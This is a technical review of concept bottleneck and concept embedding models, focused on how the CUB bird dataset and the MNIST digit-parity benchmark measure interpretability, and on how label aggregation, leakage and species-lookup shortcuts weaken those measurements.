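# Bird-Species and Digit-Parity Benchmarks for Concept-Based Models: What They Measure and Where They Fail as Tests of Interpretability

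## Concept-based models and the claims the benchmarks are meant to test

A concept-based model is a machine-learning classifier that predicts attributes with human names, called concepts, and uses them to produce or explain its answer. Most image classifiers go from pixels to an answer without intermediate steps that a person can check. If a concept-based model predicts "has a black wing", a birdwatcher can look at the photograph and see that the wing is brown. Training such a model usually requires images that people have labelled with both concepts and answers, and few such datasets exist. Researchers rely most on Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011 (CUB), a set of 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species. For controlled experiments, some use the digit-parity task, in which a model classifies a handwritten digit from the MNIST dataset as odd or even, usually by first identifying the digit.

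### From pixels to concepts to a label

The standard design is the concept bottleneck model (CBM), which *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen et al., 2020) tested on knee x-rays and on CUB. A function g maps the input x (the pixels) to a list of scores, one per concept. A second function f maps those scores to the final label, so the prediction is f(g(x)). The "bottleneck" is that f receives only the concept scores, so anything the image contributes to the label must pass through them.

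In practice g is a large neural network and f is small. For the birds, Koh and colleagues used 112 yes-or-no concepts and a single linear layer for f, so each species gets a weighted sum of the concept scores and the model predicts the species with the highest sum. Their 2020 paper traces the idea to systems from 2009 for recognising faces and animals, which ordinary neural networks soon overtook in accuracy. They added a simple way to adapt any existing network, which is to resize one layer so that it has one unit per concept and add a training term that pushes each unit to match its concept.

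A model can also predict concepts without a bottleneck, by computing the concepts and the label in parallel from the same image. In such a model, editing the predicted concepts does not change the predicted label.

Training needs a concept label c and a final label y for every image. Write L_y for the loss on the final label, a number that grows as the prediction gets worse, and L_c for the loss on the concepts, added up over all of them. Koh and colleagues compared three schemes:

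- Independent: fit g to minimise L_c(g(x), c), and separately fit f on the true concept labels to minimise L_y(f(c), y). The two parts meet only at test time, when f has to work with g's imperfect scores.
- Sequential: fit g in the same way and freeze it, then fit f on g's output to minimise L_y(f(g(x)), y). Here f can adapt to g's systematic errors.
- Joint: fit both at once to minimise L_y(f(g(x)), y) + λ·L_c(g(x), c).

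The weight λ sets how heavily joint training penalizes concept errors relative to errors in the final label. As λ approaches zero, the model becomes an ordinary classifier whose middle layer happens to have as many units as there are concepts. As λ grows without limit, joint training approaches the sequential scheme. At intermediate values, training for species accuracy can change the concept scores themselves. Koh and colleagues present this as refinement, but it also makes leakage possible, meaning that information about the final label passes through the concept layer without belonging to the named concepts. For the birds, they chose λ = 0.01 because it gave the best species accuracy among the models whose concept accuracy stayed high.

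CBMs also differ in what f receives. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (Park, 2026) defines a hard CBM as one that passes on a yes or no for each concept, and a soft CBM as one that passes on the predicted probability. Some soft models, including the sequential and joint bird models of Koh and colleagues, instead pass on the raw score from which the probability is computed. According to Park, soft scores trained together with the final layer can leak, while hard ones discard information and often lower task accuracy, the share of final labels that are correct.

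*Concept Embedding Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, Barbiero and colleagues, 2022) introduces the concept embedding model (CEM), which gives the label predictor f more information about each concept than a single number. The CEM computes two vectors for each concept, one for "present" and one for "absent", and passes f a mixture of them weighted by the concept's predicted probability. To correct a concept, a person sets that probability to 0 or 1, so f receives only the corresponding vector.

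### A worked correction

Suppose a soft CBM separates two sparrows, A and B, using two concepts, "striped chest" and "white throat". Its final layer computes

s = 4 × (striped chest) + 1 × (white throat) − 2.5

and the answer is A if s is above zero and B otherwise. The numbers are invented. The situation follows an illustration by Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026), in *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, in which a missed chest stripe leads to the wrong bird. The photograph shows an A with a striped chest and a white throat.

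| | Striped chest | White throat | s | Answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Scores from g | 0.2 | 0.9 | −0.8 | B |
| Throat set to 1 | 0.2 | 1 | −0.7 | B |
| Chest set to 1 | 1 | 0.9 | 2.4 | A |

The last two rows show interventions, in which someone replaces a predicted concept with its true value and f recomputes the answer. Correcting the throat changes almost nothing. Correcting the chest changes the predicted species, and the person making the correction only has to recognise stripes, without knowing how to identify sparrows. People can also use interventions to ask what-if questions. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues give the example of a black bird with a black beak, where changing the size from "medium" to "large" might change the answer from crow to raven.

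Interventions have two limits. First, an intervention changes a number inside the model and nothing about the bird, so it tests what the model computes from "striped chest" and not what stripes cause in nature, as Koh and colleagues explicitly state. Second, in the standard design, correcting one concept doesn't change the others. Real attributes tend to occur together (Park's example is that a black crown usually comes with a black throat), but setting the chest concept to 1 leaves the throat concept at 0.9. Several models, including Park's, also update related concepts when a person corrects one.

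The same arithmetic shows that a change in a soft score can change the answer even when the rounded score stays the same. If a second photograph has a chest score of 0.45 and the same throat score, s is 0.2 and the answer changes to A. Both photographs still round to "no stripes, white throat", so a hard model would have to treat them alike. The soft model's extra sensitivity is a virtue if faint streaks on the chest raised the score from 0.2 to 0.45, but not if the grass behind the bird did.

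### Three claims, and how they come apart

Bogani and colleagues describe the appeal of these models as twofold: the concepts serve as an explanation, and users can explore how the answer changes with them. Both halves rest on an assumption about names, so it is better to separate three claims:

- A person can read the answer from the concepts.
- The concepts mean what they are called.
- Correcting a concept corrects the answer.

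The claim about reading the answer holds more or less by construction. In the example, the chest added 0.8 to the sum and the throat 0.9, against a threshold of 2.5, and there is nothing else to know about how f reached B. The main qualification is size, since a linear layer from 112 concepts to 200 species has 22,400 weights, which nobody reads in full. Bogani and colleagues gave the participants in their experiments six concepts to limit the mental load.

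The architecture does not guarantee that a concept unit responds to the concept it is named after. If the "striped chest" unit responded to tall grass, every entry in the table above would be the same. Training rewards g for matching the concept labels, so g can rely on any visual cue that occurs with a label. The usual evidence for the names is concept accuracy, the share of concept labels that the model gets right. This is real evidence, since there is little reason to trust a model's concept names if its concept accuracy is poor. But as Koh and colleagues note in a footnote, a model that learned a spurious cue can still score well if the test images share a skew with the training images.

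Later papers make that caveat a main criticism. *Towards Faithful Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) argues that most CBM designs do not guarantee faithful explanations, because the concept layer may detect concepts inaccurately or encode unintended predictive information. In *CBM-Bench*, Alshami, Agnihotri and colleagues (2026) add that the promised benefits depend on concepts that respond to the right visual evidence, stay distinct from one another and carry no hidden extra information about the task. They also observe that researchers still judge CBMs mostly by task and concept accuracy, both of which can be high even when those conditions fail.

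Whether a correction helps depends on f as well as g, as the 2020 x-ray experiments illustrate. Koh and colleagues trained one joint model with a λ too small for that task, and its error rose slightly when they replaced its predicted concepts with the true ones. In another comparison, they replaced a three-layer f with a linear one. The two versions had similar task and concept accuracy before any correction, but corrections helped the linear version less, and the researchers could not explain why. They concluded that task and concept accuracy are not enough to determine how well a model will respond to intervention.

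A good intervention result is decent evidence that f uses the concepts sensibly, but weak evidence that g detects them. When someone replaces every concept with its true value, the prediction becomes f(c), which doesn't depend on the image or g. An independently trained model could therefore pass the test perfectly even if its chest detector responded only to grass.

### Faithfulness

An explanation is faithful if it agrees with what actually determines the model's output. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) defines faithfulness as the extent to which an explanation accurately reflects the model's behaviour for a particular input. An explanation can be faithful even when the model is wrong about the world. "The answer is B because the model detected no stripes" is a faithful explanation of the sparrow mistake,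 provided the unit responds to stripes. If the unit responds to grass, the explanation is unfaithful, even on photographs the model classifies correctly.

The definition sounds clear enough to measure. Unfortunately the published measures disagree. Shanklin and colleagues examine three, all of which compare the model's score for its answer before and after someone changes the input:

- Infidelity applies to explanations that assign an importance value to every input feature. It is the average squared gap between the change in score that those values predict and the change that occurs, and lower is better.
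- Sufficiency applies to explanations that pick out a few features. It is the drop in score when only those features remain. Lower is better here as well.
- Comprehensiveness is the drop in score after deleting the chosen features, and higher is better.

They prove that any two of these measures can rank the same two explanations in opposite order. Suppose, for example, that a model gives a species a score of 0.8 if it detects a striped chest, a white throat or both, and adds 0.1 for a pale brow. A bird with all three features scores 0.9. One explanation cites the chest and another cites the brow. Keeping only the chest lowers the score by 0.1 and keeping only the brow lowers it by 0.8, so sufficiency favours the chest. Deleting the chest leaves the score unchanged, because the throat is still there, while deleting the brow lowers it by 0.1, so comprehensiveness favours the brow. Neither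 measure is wrong, because sufficiency tests whether the cited evidence is enough for the answer and comprehensiveness tests whether it is necessary.

Shanklin and colleagues conclude that "faithful" is an incomplete requirement, and that evaluators have to fill in the missing parts and justify their choices for each use. Their proofs cover explanations based on input features, not concept-based models, but the conclusion probably carries over because a short list of decisive concepts has much the same form as a short list of decisive features. If so, the word "faithful" in a paper about birds means little unless the reader knows which test was used.

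### Why two small datasets matter so much

In *Measuring What Matters*, Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues (2026) counted the datasets used in 123 papers on CBMs published since 2020. CUB appears in 72 of the papers. The next most common datasets, one of animal photographs and one of celebrity faces, appear in 22 and 21. Researchers reuse the same few datasets mainly because new ones take so much labeling. A task with a hundred concepts needs a hundred extra labels per example.

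Skirzyński and colleagues checked the ten most common datasets for four problems and found all four in CUB: noisy concept labels, missing labels (for instance, where the photograph does not show the body part), subjective labels, and no well-defined use, meaning that correcting a bird's concepts serves no practical purpose. The only other dataset with all four problems was one of restaurant reviews. Researchers also clean the bird labels before training, typically by giving every photograph of a species the same concepts, which changes what concept accuracy means. Because more than half of the literature relies on CUB, an oddity in its labels can be mistaken for a general fact about the models. Skirzyński and colleagues similarly point out that researchers using such evaluations can confuse a flaw in the architecture with a flaw in the data.

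None of their ten datasets contains digits. Researchers use digit parity as a test where they know the right answer in advance. In *Learn to explain yourself, when you can*, Lockhart, Magazzeni and Veloso (2022) describe turning the ten MNIST digit labels into ten concepts ("is a three", "is a four") and making odd or even the new final label. Nobody has to judge whether a bird's chest counts as striped, and a digit is odd exactly when it is a one, three, five, seven or nine. In *Entropy-based Logic Explanations of Neural Networks*, Barbiero, Ciravegna and colleagues (2021) could therefore extract a logical formula from a trained model and compare it with the correct one, which no one can do for 200 species of birds.

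The digit-parity task is less realistic than bird identification. Exactly one of its ten concepts is true of any digit, whereas a bird has many attributes at once, and people can easily tell odd from even without a model. But because the rule linking concepts to labels is known, an experimenter can deliberately make the concepts uninformative. In *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) kept only the concepts "is a four" and "is a five", then removed every four and five from the images and balanced the numbers of odd and even digits. Both concepts are false for every remaining image, so a model that used only what the concepts name would be right half the time. Accuracy reliably above 50% must come from other information.

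## Audits of the labels: how the bird and digit concepts were made

Concept accuracy is no more informative than the concept labels it is measured against. The bird labels began as descriptions by crowdworkers who were not bird experts. Koh and colleagues later replaced these with one fixed description per species, and most work on bird concepts has followed them. A one-line rule derives the digit concepts from the existing MNIST labels, so they need no annotators.

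### Collecting the bird labels

Wah, Branson and colleagues built CUB for research on telling similar categories apart, nine years before Koh and colleagues used it for concept bottlenecks. *The Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011 Dataset* (2011) describes how they searched the photo-sharing site Flickr for each of 200 species, then asked several workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid tasks, to check each result. Most species ended up with 60 photographs. Identifying the species was hard for the software of the time, and their baseline program named the right one in only 10.3% of uncropped photographs.

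The list of attributes comes from whatbird.com, a website that helps people identify birds. The list has 28 groups, such as belly colour, each with several options (15 for belly colour). Each option is a separate yes-or-no attribute, which makes 312 in total. Each photograph's description came from a single worker.

Workers also rated their certainty. Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, describe a four-point scale: "not observable", "guessing", "probably" and "definitely". Collins, Raman and colleagues (2023), in *Human Uncertainty in Concept-Based AI Systems*, point out that one rating covers a whole group. A worker who hesitated between a red and a reddish-brown belly could choose "probably" but could not record the other colour. Anyone who uses the ratings must also decide what probability "probably" stands for, and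 Collins and colleagues note that this choice affects model performance.

The body parts got more attention, with five workers per photograph clicking on the position of each of 15 parts, such as the beak, throat and tail, or marking the part as hidden. Wah and colleagues took the median of the five positions. Van Horn, Branson and colleagues (2015), in *Building a bird recognition app and large scale dataset with citizen scientists*, found that Mechanical Turk workers located bird parts about as accurately as volunteer birdwatchers did. The same pool of workers was poor at naming species. In a quiz with 37 possible answers, even the combined vote of ten workers was wrong more than 30% of the time. Describing a bird's belly is probably harder than clicking on it and easier than naming the species. Wah and colleagues warned that part locations and attributes are more open to error and subjective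 judgement than species labels.

The dataset's documentation, which the GitHub user shiyegao reposted in *cub200*, lists two kinds of attribute file. One records, for each photograph and attribute, whether the worker marked the attribute present, how certain the worker was and how many seconds the answer took. The other gives the percentage of the time that people judged each attribute present in each species. CUB therefore came with a graded description of each species, but most concept-based models use a cruder version.

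### From 312 attributes to 112

Koh and colleagues gave two reasons for not training on the individual judgements. Each came from one non-expert, and some options are so similar that workers used them interchangeably. For the same species, some chose a red belly and others a rufous (reddish-brown) one. They processed the labels in two steps:

1. Majority vote. For each species and attribute, count the photographs in which the worker marked the attribute present. If they make up more than half, mark it present in every photograph of that species, and otherwise mark it absent in every one.
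2. Filter. Keep only the attributes that are still present in at least 10 of the 200 species after the vote. This leaves 112.

The vote can mislabel birds or delete an attribute, as two invented cases show. Suppose 33 of a species' 60 photographs show males with black crowns and 27 show females with brown ones. After the vote, all 60 birds are labelled as having black crowns, including the females. Now suppose 27 workers called the belly red, 24 called it rufous and 9 called it buff. No colour has a majority, so the vote removes the inconsistency between red and rufous by leaving the species with no belly colour.

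Koh and colleagues gave every photograph of a species the same attribute labels. They considered this approximation mostly true for CUB, but acknowledged exceptions when body parts are hidden or when birds of one species differ by sex or age. They chose to use class-level labels for the birds, but the CBM design doesn't require them, since their x-ray data had separate concept labels for each image.

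They gave less explanation for the filter. On the x-rays, they had found that rare concepts offered too few positive examples to learn from and made the final predictions worse. *A Closer Look at the Intervention Procedure of Concept Bottleneck Models* (2023), which uses the same bird processing, also gives scarcity as the reason for filtering the bird attributes. It defends the vote because the original labels are very noisy and voting improves performance, but warns that voting can make a model less fair in some cases. The filter also removes attributes that a birdwatcher would look for to identify a bird, such as one that only three species share.

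Wah and colleagues collected about 3.7 million individual judgements (312 attributes for each of 11,788 photographs). After processing, the concept labels for the whole dataset fit in a table with 200 rows and 112 columns, or 22,400 entries.

### Two labels for the same photograph

Researchers can therefore label the same 112 concepts with either the original per-image labels or the class-level ones. Saralajew and colleagues compared the two for every photograph-concept pair and found that they agreed about 82% of the time. Agreement rose to only 84% when they kept just the labels that workers had given with the highest certainty, roughly half of the total, so workers' uncertainty explains little of the mismatch.

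The 82% figure is raw agreement, which also makes the labels look better than they are because it isn't corrected for chance. According to Koh and colleagues, "absent" labels outnumber "present" ones by about nine to one for the average concept, so even two unrelated sets of labels would agree on well over half of the pairs.

Saralajew and colleagues trace the disagreements to three causes:

- Visibility. A photograph may hide the bird's legs, but the class-level label still marks the usual leg colour as present. Agreement is lower for fine details of shape and for tails than for overall colour and size.
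- Aggregation. The vote erases real variation within a species, as with the brown-crowned females above.
- Annotator error. In one of their examples, the worker marked body and tail attributes in a photograph that shows only the bird's head.

Their breakdown suggests that visibility is not the largest cause of disagreement, although they call it a primary driver because the concept groups with the lowest agreement are also the ones that are most often hidden in photographs. When a part is hidden, the class-level label marks the concept as present and the worker does not. But in 64–65% of the disagreements, the worker marked the concept as present and the class-level label has it as absent. Out of every 100 pairs, the vote removed about 12 concepts that a worker had reported and added about 6 that the worker had not. The 12 must include real variation, mistakes and differences in vocabulary,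 such as "red" and "rufous". Because each photograph had only one worker, it is impossible to distinguish these causes using the labels alone.

Researchers grade models against the class-level labels, so a detector that reproduced every worker's judgement exactly would score only 82%, whereas the bird models of Koh and colleagues score about 97%. Saralajew and colleagues conclude that a model can score well above 82% only by predicting concepts that are typical of the species but not visible in the photograph. This seems a little too strong, because where a worker made a mistake and the class-level label is right, a detector that relied on the correct body part would match the label. Such a detector could therefore exceed 82%, though how far depends on the workers' error rate, which nobody has measured in this comparison.

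One of their results suggests that the error rate is considerable. They trained CBMs and CEMs on the per-image labels and scored them against both sets of labels. The models matched the class-level labels on about 84% of pairs but the per-image labels on only about 80%, despite being trained on the latter. Individual mistakes may average out over thousands of photographs, leaving the models closer to the majority's labels than to any single worker's. But the same pattern would appear if the models had learned to recognise species and attach each one's usual attributes.

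The same architectures scored about 95% when the researchers used class-level labels for both training and grading. Before comparing a bird model at 95% concept accuracy with another at 80%, a reader should check which labels each paper used.

### How much the concepts reveal about the species

Saralajew and colleagues estimated how often a model could name a bird's species from only what the worker reported about the photograph. They trained a linear model, a small neural network and a set of decision trees on the 112 per-image labels, with no access to the pixels. The neural network did best, naming the right species for 37.5% of the test photographs. Random guessing would be right 0.5% of the time, so the labels carry a lot of information about the species. But bird CBMs commonly exceed 70%, so they appear to use much more information than the labels carry.

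The three classifiers performed similarly, which suggests that the labels limit accuracy more than the classifiers do. When the researchers hid every label below the highest certainty, accuracy fell sharply, presumably because a guess about a bird's belly is still more informative than no label.

Saralajew and colleagues call 37.5% the centre of a "reference band". They explicitly reject treating it as the most that an honest CBM could achieve and counting anything above it as cheating. Their main reason is that the labels are noisy. If two species differ only in belly colour, and workers report the colour correctly 80% of the time, a classifier given only those reports will be right about 80% of the time. A model that uses the same single concept but detects the colour perfectly will always be right.

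The yes-or-no format also discards information. A worker can mark a breast as yellow, but not as the pale yellow that separates one warbler from another, which a soft concept score could legitimately reflect. A small training set probably lowers the figure further. CUB has 5,994 training photographs, about 30 per species, which is not much for learning how often workers assign each of 112 attributes to each species.

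The figure is still a useful warning, because a model with 75% species accuracy must be getting information beyond the workers' yes-or-no answers. It may detect the named attributes more precisely than the workers did, or recognise the species in some other way. The labels aren't enough to tell which, so Saralajew and colleagues then probed trained models.

### Filling in the concepts from the species

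Class-level labels create a further problem. If y is the species and c is the list of 112 concept labels, the majority vote makes c a fixed function of y:

c = T(y),

where T(y) is the species' row in the 200-by-112 table. A model that recognises the species from any cue at all, such as the shape of the head or the water behind the bird, can therefore output that row. It will get all 112 concepts right without examining any of them, including the leg colour of a duck whose legs are under water. Saralajew and colleagues describe this as using the predicted species as the key to a lookup table.

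The shortcut works well even when the model sometimes gets the species wrong. Let a be the share of photographs for which it picks the right species. When it picks a wrong one, let s be the average share of the 112 entries that the wrong row has in common with the right one. Then

concept accuracy = a + (1 − a) × s.

The joint bird model of Koh and colleagues has a species accuracy of about 80% and a concept accuracy of about 97%. A pure lookup model with the same species accuracy would match that concept accuracy if, when it chose the wrong species, about 85% of that species' concept labels were still correct for the bird. This is plausible because most labels are "absent" and models tend to confuse species that look alike. The 97% concept accuracy is therefore poor evidence that the joint model doesn't work by lookup, though the calculation doesn't show that it does.

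A lookup model can still use the shortcut when the concepts are hard, meaning yes or no. Each species has its own row in the table, so 112 correct yes-or-no answers are enough to identify the species. The model can therefore pass its guess through the bottleneck as the answers in that species' row, even though researchers often treat hard concepts as a protection against leakage.

Per-image labels make the shortcut only somewhat less effective. A model that always recognised the species and copied its row would still score about 82% against them. The CBMs and CEMs that Saralajew and colleagues trained on per-image labels did no better, scoring about 80%. The informative pairs are those where the per-image label differs from the species label, because a perfect lookup model would never match the worker there. Many of the workers' mistakes also fall among those pairs, so a clean test would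 need several careful annotators per photograph.

### Wrong species names and familiar photographs

The species labels also contain errors. Experts from the Cornell Lab of Ornithology reviewed all of CUB for Van Horn and colleagues and found 494 photographs labeled with the wrong species, a little over 4% of the dataset. Of these, 242 showed another of CUB's 200 species and 252 showed species that CUB doesn't cover. When concepts are labeled by class, a photograph with the wrong species label also gets that species' concept labels.

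Experts who checked the original Flickr results found that the crowdworkers had also rejected an average of 11.6% of the correct photographs of each species. Van Horn and colleagues say that these tended to be the most difficult ones. The birds in CUB are therefore probably easier to identify than birds in ordinary photographs.

Wrong species labels do surprisingly little harm during training. In experiments by Van Horn and colleagues, error rates of 5–15% in the training labels raised the error on clean test images by only about one percentage point. Errors in the test set are more serious, because a model that correctly identifies a mislabelled bird is marked wrong. In *Facing the Hard Problems in FGVC* (fine-grained visual categorization), Anderson, Gwilliam and colleagues (2020) applied the experts' corrections to both the training and test sets and removed the 252 photographs that didn't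 belong. All ten image classifiers they tried gained 2–3 percentage points in accuracy. None was a concept-based model, but the original labels probably make CBMs' species accuracy look a little low too. Since every method gained a similar amount, correcting the labels may not change which model ranks highest.

Caltech warns on the dataset's web page that some CUB photographs are also in ImageNet, a much larger collection of labelled web images. Researchers usually build a bird model from a network already trained to classify ImageNet, as Koh and colleagues did, so the network may have seen some of the test photographs before.

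CUB and ImageNet have few identical photographs in common. *Spatial Transformer Networks* (2015) reports that 22 of the 5,794 CUB test images are in the ImageNet training set, and that its bird classifier reaches 84.0% accuracy without them. The blogger guopei compared file checksums in *Overlap Between ImageNet and CUB*, confirmed those 22 and found one more pair. Getting all 22 right purely from memory would raise a model's accuracy by less than half a percentage point. *A Dataset is Worth 1 MB* (2026) reports only two CUB photographs in a version of ImageNet with 14.2 million images, neither of them in the paper's own, smaller test split. Its count included only near-perfect pixel matches, which would miss resized copies.

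Pretraining on bird photographs in general could matter more than these duplicates. Van Horn and colleagues counted 59 bird categories in ImageNet, with about 1,300 training photographs each, or roughly 77,000 in total. The CUB training set has 5,994. A network pretrained on ImageNet can therefore distinguish many kinds of bird before any training on concept labels, which plausibly makes the lookup shortcut easier to learn.

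### Digit concepts

The digit-parity task avoids most of these problems because there is so little to annotate. If MNIST labels an image as the digit d, the ten concepts that Lockhart, Magazzeni and Veloso describe follow from a single rule, with j running from 0 to 9:

c_j = 1 if d = j, and 0 otherwise.

The concepts are exhaustive (at least one is always true) and mutually exclusive (never more than one). The final label, 1 for odd and 0 for even, is a fixed function of them:

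y = c_1 + c_3 + c_5 + c_7 + c_9.

The digit concepts are exact in that they follow from the digit label without anyone's judgement. If MNIST listed a 4 as a 9, two of the ten concepts and the parity would be wrong, but the formula would still hold. The birds have no known rule of this kind, and the 37.5% result suggests that the per-image labels, at least, may not contain enough information for one.

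With class-level bird labels, the species also determines every concept. The digit concepts determine parity, but a model can't infer them from parity alone, because knowing that a digit is odd still leaves five possibilities.

Because the original digit labels are certain, experimenters can add uncertainty in known amounts, whereas the amount of noise in the bird labels is unknown. Collins and colleagues did this in UMNIST, a related dataset in which each example contains several digits and the task is to add them up. They blended images of different digits and softened the concept labels to match, with a setting δ that ranges from 0 (no uncertainty) to 1 (random concept labels).

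The ten digit concepts are mutually exclusive, so they carry no more information than one ten-way label, and the explanation "it is a seven, therefore it is odd" has a single step. A bird model has to combine many attributes that are true at once, and the digit task can't show whether a model does this well. Concept accuracy is also easy to misread here. A model that predicts "absent" for all ten concepts on every image has a concept accuracy of 90% without recognising a single digit. The share of images for which the correct digit gets the highest score is more informative.

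The digits also have no equivalent of the birds' 15 body parts. The concept "is a seven" describes the whole digit, so no annotation marks which part of the image a model should use. The table lists the questions researchers can answer with each kind of annotation.

| Question | Birds, per-image labels | Birds, class-level labels | Digits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Is the concept true of this image? | Roughly, by one worker's judgement | No, only whether it is typical of the species | Yes |
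| How sure was the annotator? | Yes, on a four-point scale | No | Not applicable |
| Does the score respond to the right body part? | Yes, if the concept names a part | Yes, if the concept names a part | No |
| Does the model's rule match the correct one? | No known rule | Only against the table that the vote produced | Yes |

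## Accuracy comparisons and simulated interventions on birds

Papers on concept-based models usually report task accuracy and concept accuracy on the bird benchmark. Many also simulate interventions, using a program to correct the model's concepts a few at a time. Concept accuracy and the simulations usually rely on class-level labels, so a good result on either can have more than one cause.

### The 2020 comparison

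Koh and colleagues tested whether a bottleneck reduces accuracy. They built all their bird models on the same image network, Inception-v3, and trained an ordinary version to predict species without concept labels. To check whether the ordinary network had learned the concepts anyway, they trained probes, simple classifiers that try to predict each concept from a network's internal values.

| Model | Species error | Concept error |
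| --- | --- | --- |
| Independent | 24.0% | 3.4% |
| Sequential | 24.3% | 3.4% |
| Joint | 19.9% | 3.1% |
| Ordinary network | 17.5% | 9.3% (probes) |

Koh and colleagues described the bottleneck models as comparable in accuracy to the ordinary network. This is fair for the joint model, which came within 2.4 percentage points, but generous for the other two, which were more than six points behind. The joint model is also the only one in which training for species accuracy can change what the concept scores mean.

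Two further baselines show why accuracy falls. The ordinary network in the table already had a layer of 112 units, none tied to a concept, and removing that layer changed its error only from 17.5% to 17.3%. The loss therefore comes from making the units match the concepts, and almost none of it from the narrow layer itself. Koh and colleagues also trained a network without a bottleneck to predict concepts alongside species. It had the lowest species error of all, 16.2%, so the concept labels do help a network tell species apart when it doesn't have to rely on them alone.

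The joint model also had a slightly lower concept error than the other two. This makes sense because the concept labels were class-level, so a model can predict them from the species alone. On the x-rays, where each image had its own concept labels, joint training made the concept predictions slightly worse.

### Accuracy in 2026

Alshami and colleagues repeated the comparison with six concept-based models, all built on the image network ResNet-50, and averaged three training runs for each. An ordinary ResNet-50 named the right species for 73% of the photographs. The original soft CBM reached 70%, a CEM 73% and three hard CBMs 72–73%. These five models all had a concept accuracy of 95–96%. The sixth model, MCBM, had the best species accuracy, 74%, but a concept accuracy of only 72%.

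On these figures, the accuracy lost by adding a bottleneck has almost disappeared. The baselines also differ, with the ordinary network of 2020 right 82.5% of the time, nearly ten points more often than the one in 2026. Species accuracy depends heavily on the image network and how researchers train it, so it means little without a baseline from the same study. *Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (Marcou, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2026) provides a third set of figures, using the smaller ResNet-18.

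| Study | Image network | Ordinary classifier | Concept-based models |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Koh and colleagues | Inception-v3 | 82.5% | 75.7–80.1% |
| Alshami and colleagues | ResNet-50 | 73% | 70–74% |
| Marcou and colleagues | ResNet-18 | 68.6% | 69.6–71.8% |

The ordinary classifiers differ by 14 points, far more than the models within any row differ from one another. The two studies used different image networks, amounts of training data and image sizes. Koh and colleagues trained their final models on all 5,994 training photographs, at 299 pixels across. Marcou and colleagues kept a fifth of those photographs for validation and used images 224 pixels across.

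Two results aren't necessarily comparable even if both models use the same type of network. De Santis, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations*, also used ResNet-18, but started from a ready-made version that reaches 76.7% on the birds. Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models*, report 86.7% for a concept-based model built on a ResNet-18 that they describe as pretrained and fine-tuned on CUB. They compare this with 81.0% and 74.3% for two earlier models, figures they copied from the original papers. Readers can't tell how much of the lead comes from the model's design. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) attributes one model's weak bird results to its image network, the only one in that comparison without pretraining on CUB.

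### What a concept accuracy of 97% is worth

Most concept labels are "absent", so a model can get most of them right without learning anything, by predicting "absent" for every concept in every photograph. A concept accuracy of 97% is easier to judge when compared with the accuracy of this constant prediction.

Always answering "absent" would score at most about 90%. Koh and colleagues report an average ratio of "present" to "absent" labels of about 1:9, but they calculated the ratio separately for each concept, to balance the training. Rare concepts pull the average up, so it can overstate the share of labels that are "absent". Suppose there are only two concepts, one present in 12 of the 200 species and the other in 60. "Absent" outnumbers "present" by 15.7 to 1 for the first and by 2.3 to 1 for the second, so the average is 9 to 1. Yet 18% of the labels are "present", so always answering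 "absent" scores 82%.

Other figures in the same paper allow a rough check on the 112 real concepts. Besides the error rate, Koh and colleagues give an F1 score, which measures how well a model finds the "present" labels. Let h be the share of all labels that the model correctly marks "present", and e the share it gets wrong. Then

F1 = 2h / (2h + e), which gives h = F1 × e / (2 × (1 − F1)).

The bottleneck models have an F1 of 0.92 and get about 3.4% of labels wrong, which implies that they correctly predict "present" for about 20% of all labels. If half of their errors are missed concepts, about 21% of all labels are "present". The probes have an F1 of 0.77 and get 9.3% of labels wrong, and the same calculation gives 20%. This is only an estimate, because it treats F1 as a single score over all the labels, whereas Koh and colleagues describe theirs as an average. But the two results are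 close, and they imply that always answering "absent" would be right for about 80% of labels.

The 2020 bottleneck models close about 85% of the gap between 80% and a perfect score, most of the 2026 models close 75–80%, and the probes close a little more than half. If the starting point were 90% instead, the probes would close almost none of the gap.

MCBM's 72% is below what the constant answer would score. Its concept scores may still rank the photographs sensibly, but with the usual cut-off between "present" and "absent" in the wrong place for them. Whether or not they do, a person who read the concepts as yes or no would often get a false description of the bird, even though this model named the species best.

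Marcou and colleagues use a measure that the imbalance doesn't inflate. For each concept, they take the probability that a photograph labelled "present" gets a higher score than one labelled "absent". Constant answers and random guesses both get 50%, while all of their models get about 98% with the full set of concepts. The imbalance therefore can't explain these results. The models do predict the class-level labels well, but they could do so by recognising the species and filling in its usual attributes.

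### How a simulated correction works

No people took part in the intervention experiments of Koh and colleagues. A program with access to the labels played the part of the expert. For each test photograph, it worked as follows:

1. Let the model predict all 112 concepts and the species.
2. Choose a group of related concepts at random. "Solid", "striped" and "multi-coloured" back patterns belong to one group, because a person who looks at the back can settle all of them at once. There are 28 groups.
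3. Look up the class-level labels of the bird's species for that group. If CUB's records show that the body part isn't visible in this photograph, use "absent" for every concept in the group instead.
4. Replace the model's values with these answers and recompute the species.
5. Choose another group and repeat.

Koh and colleagues then plotted species accuracy against the number of corrected groups. Accuracy rose substantially, but only after several corrections. They point out that many of the randomly chosen groups were probably irrelevant to the bird. On the x-rays, they had instead corrected the most useful concepts first, in an order they chose using validation images.

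The fourth step is simple for the independent model because its final layer was trained on zeros and ones. The final layers of the sequential and joint models receive raw scores, which have no fixed maximum or minimum. For these two models, Koh and colleagues used the 95th percentile of each concept's scores over the training photographs for "present" and the 5th percentile for "absent".

This rule treats rare and common concepts differently. Suppose a concept is present in 12 of the 200 species, or 6% of the photographs, and the model ranks every photograph correctly. The 95th percentile then falls in the lowest-ranked sixth of the photographs that show the concept, so the correction is a weak yes. For a concept present in 60 species, the same percentile falls in the highest-ranked sixth, so the correction is a strong yes.

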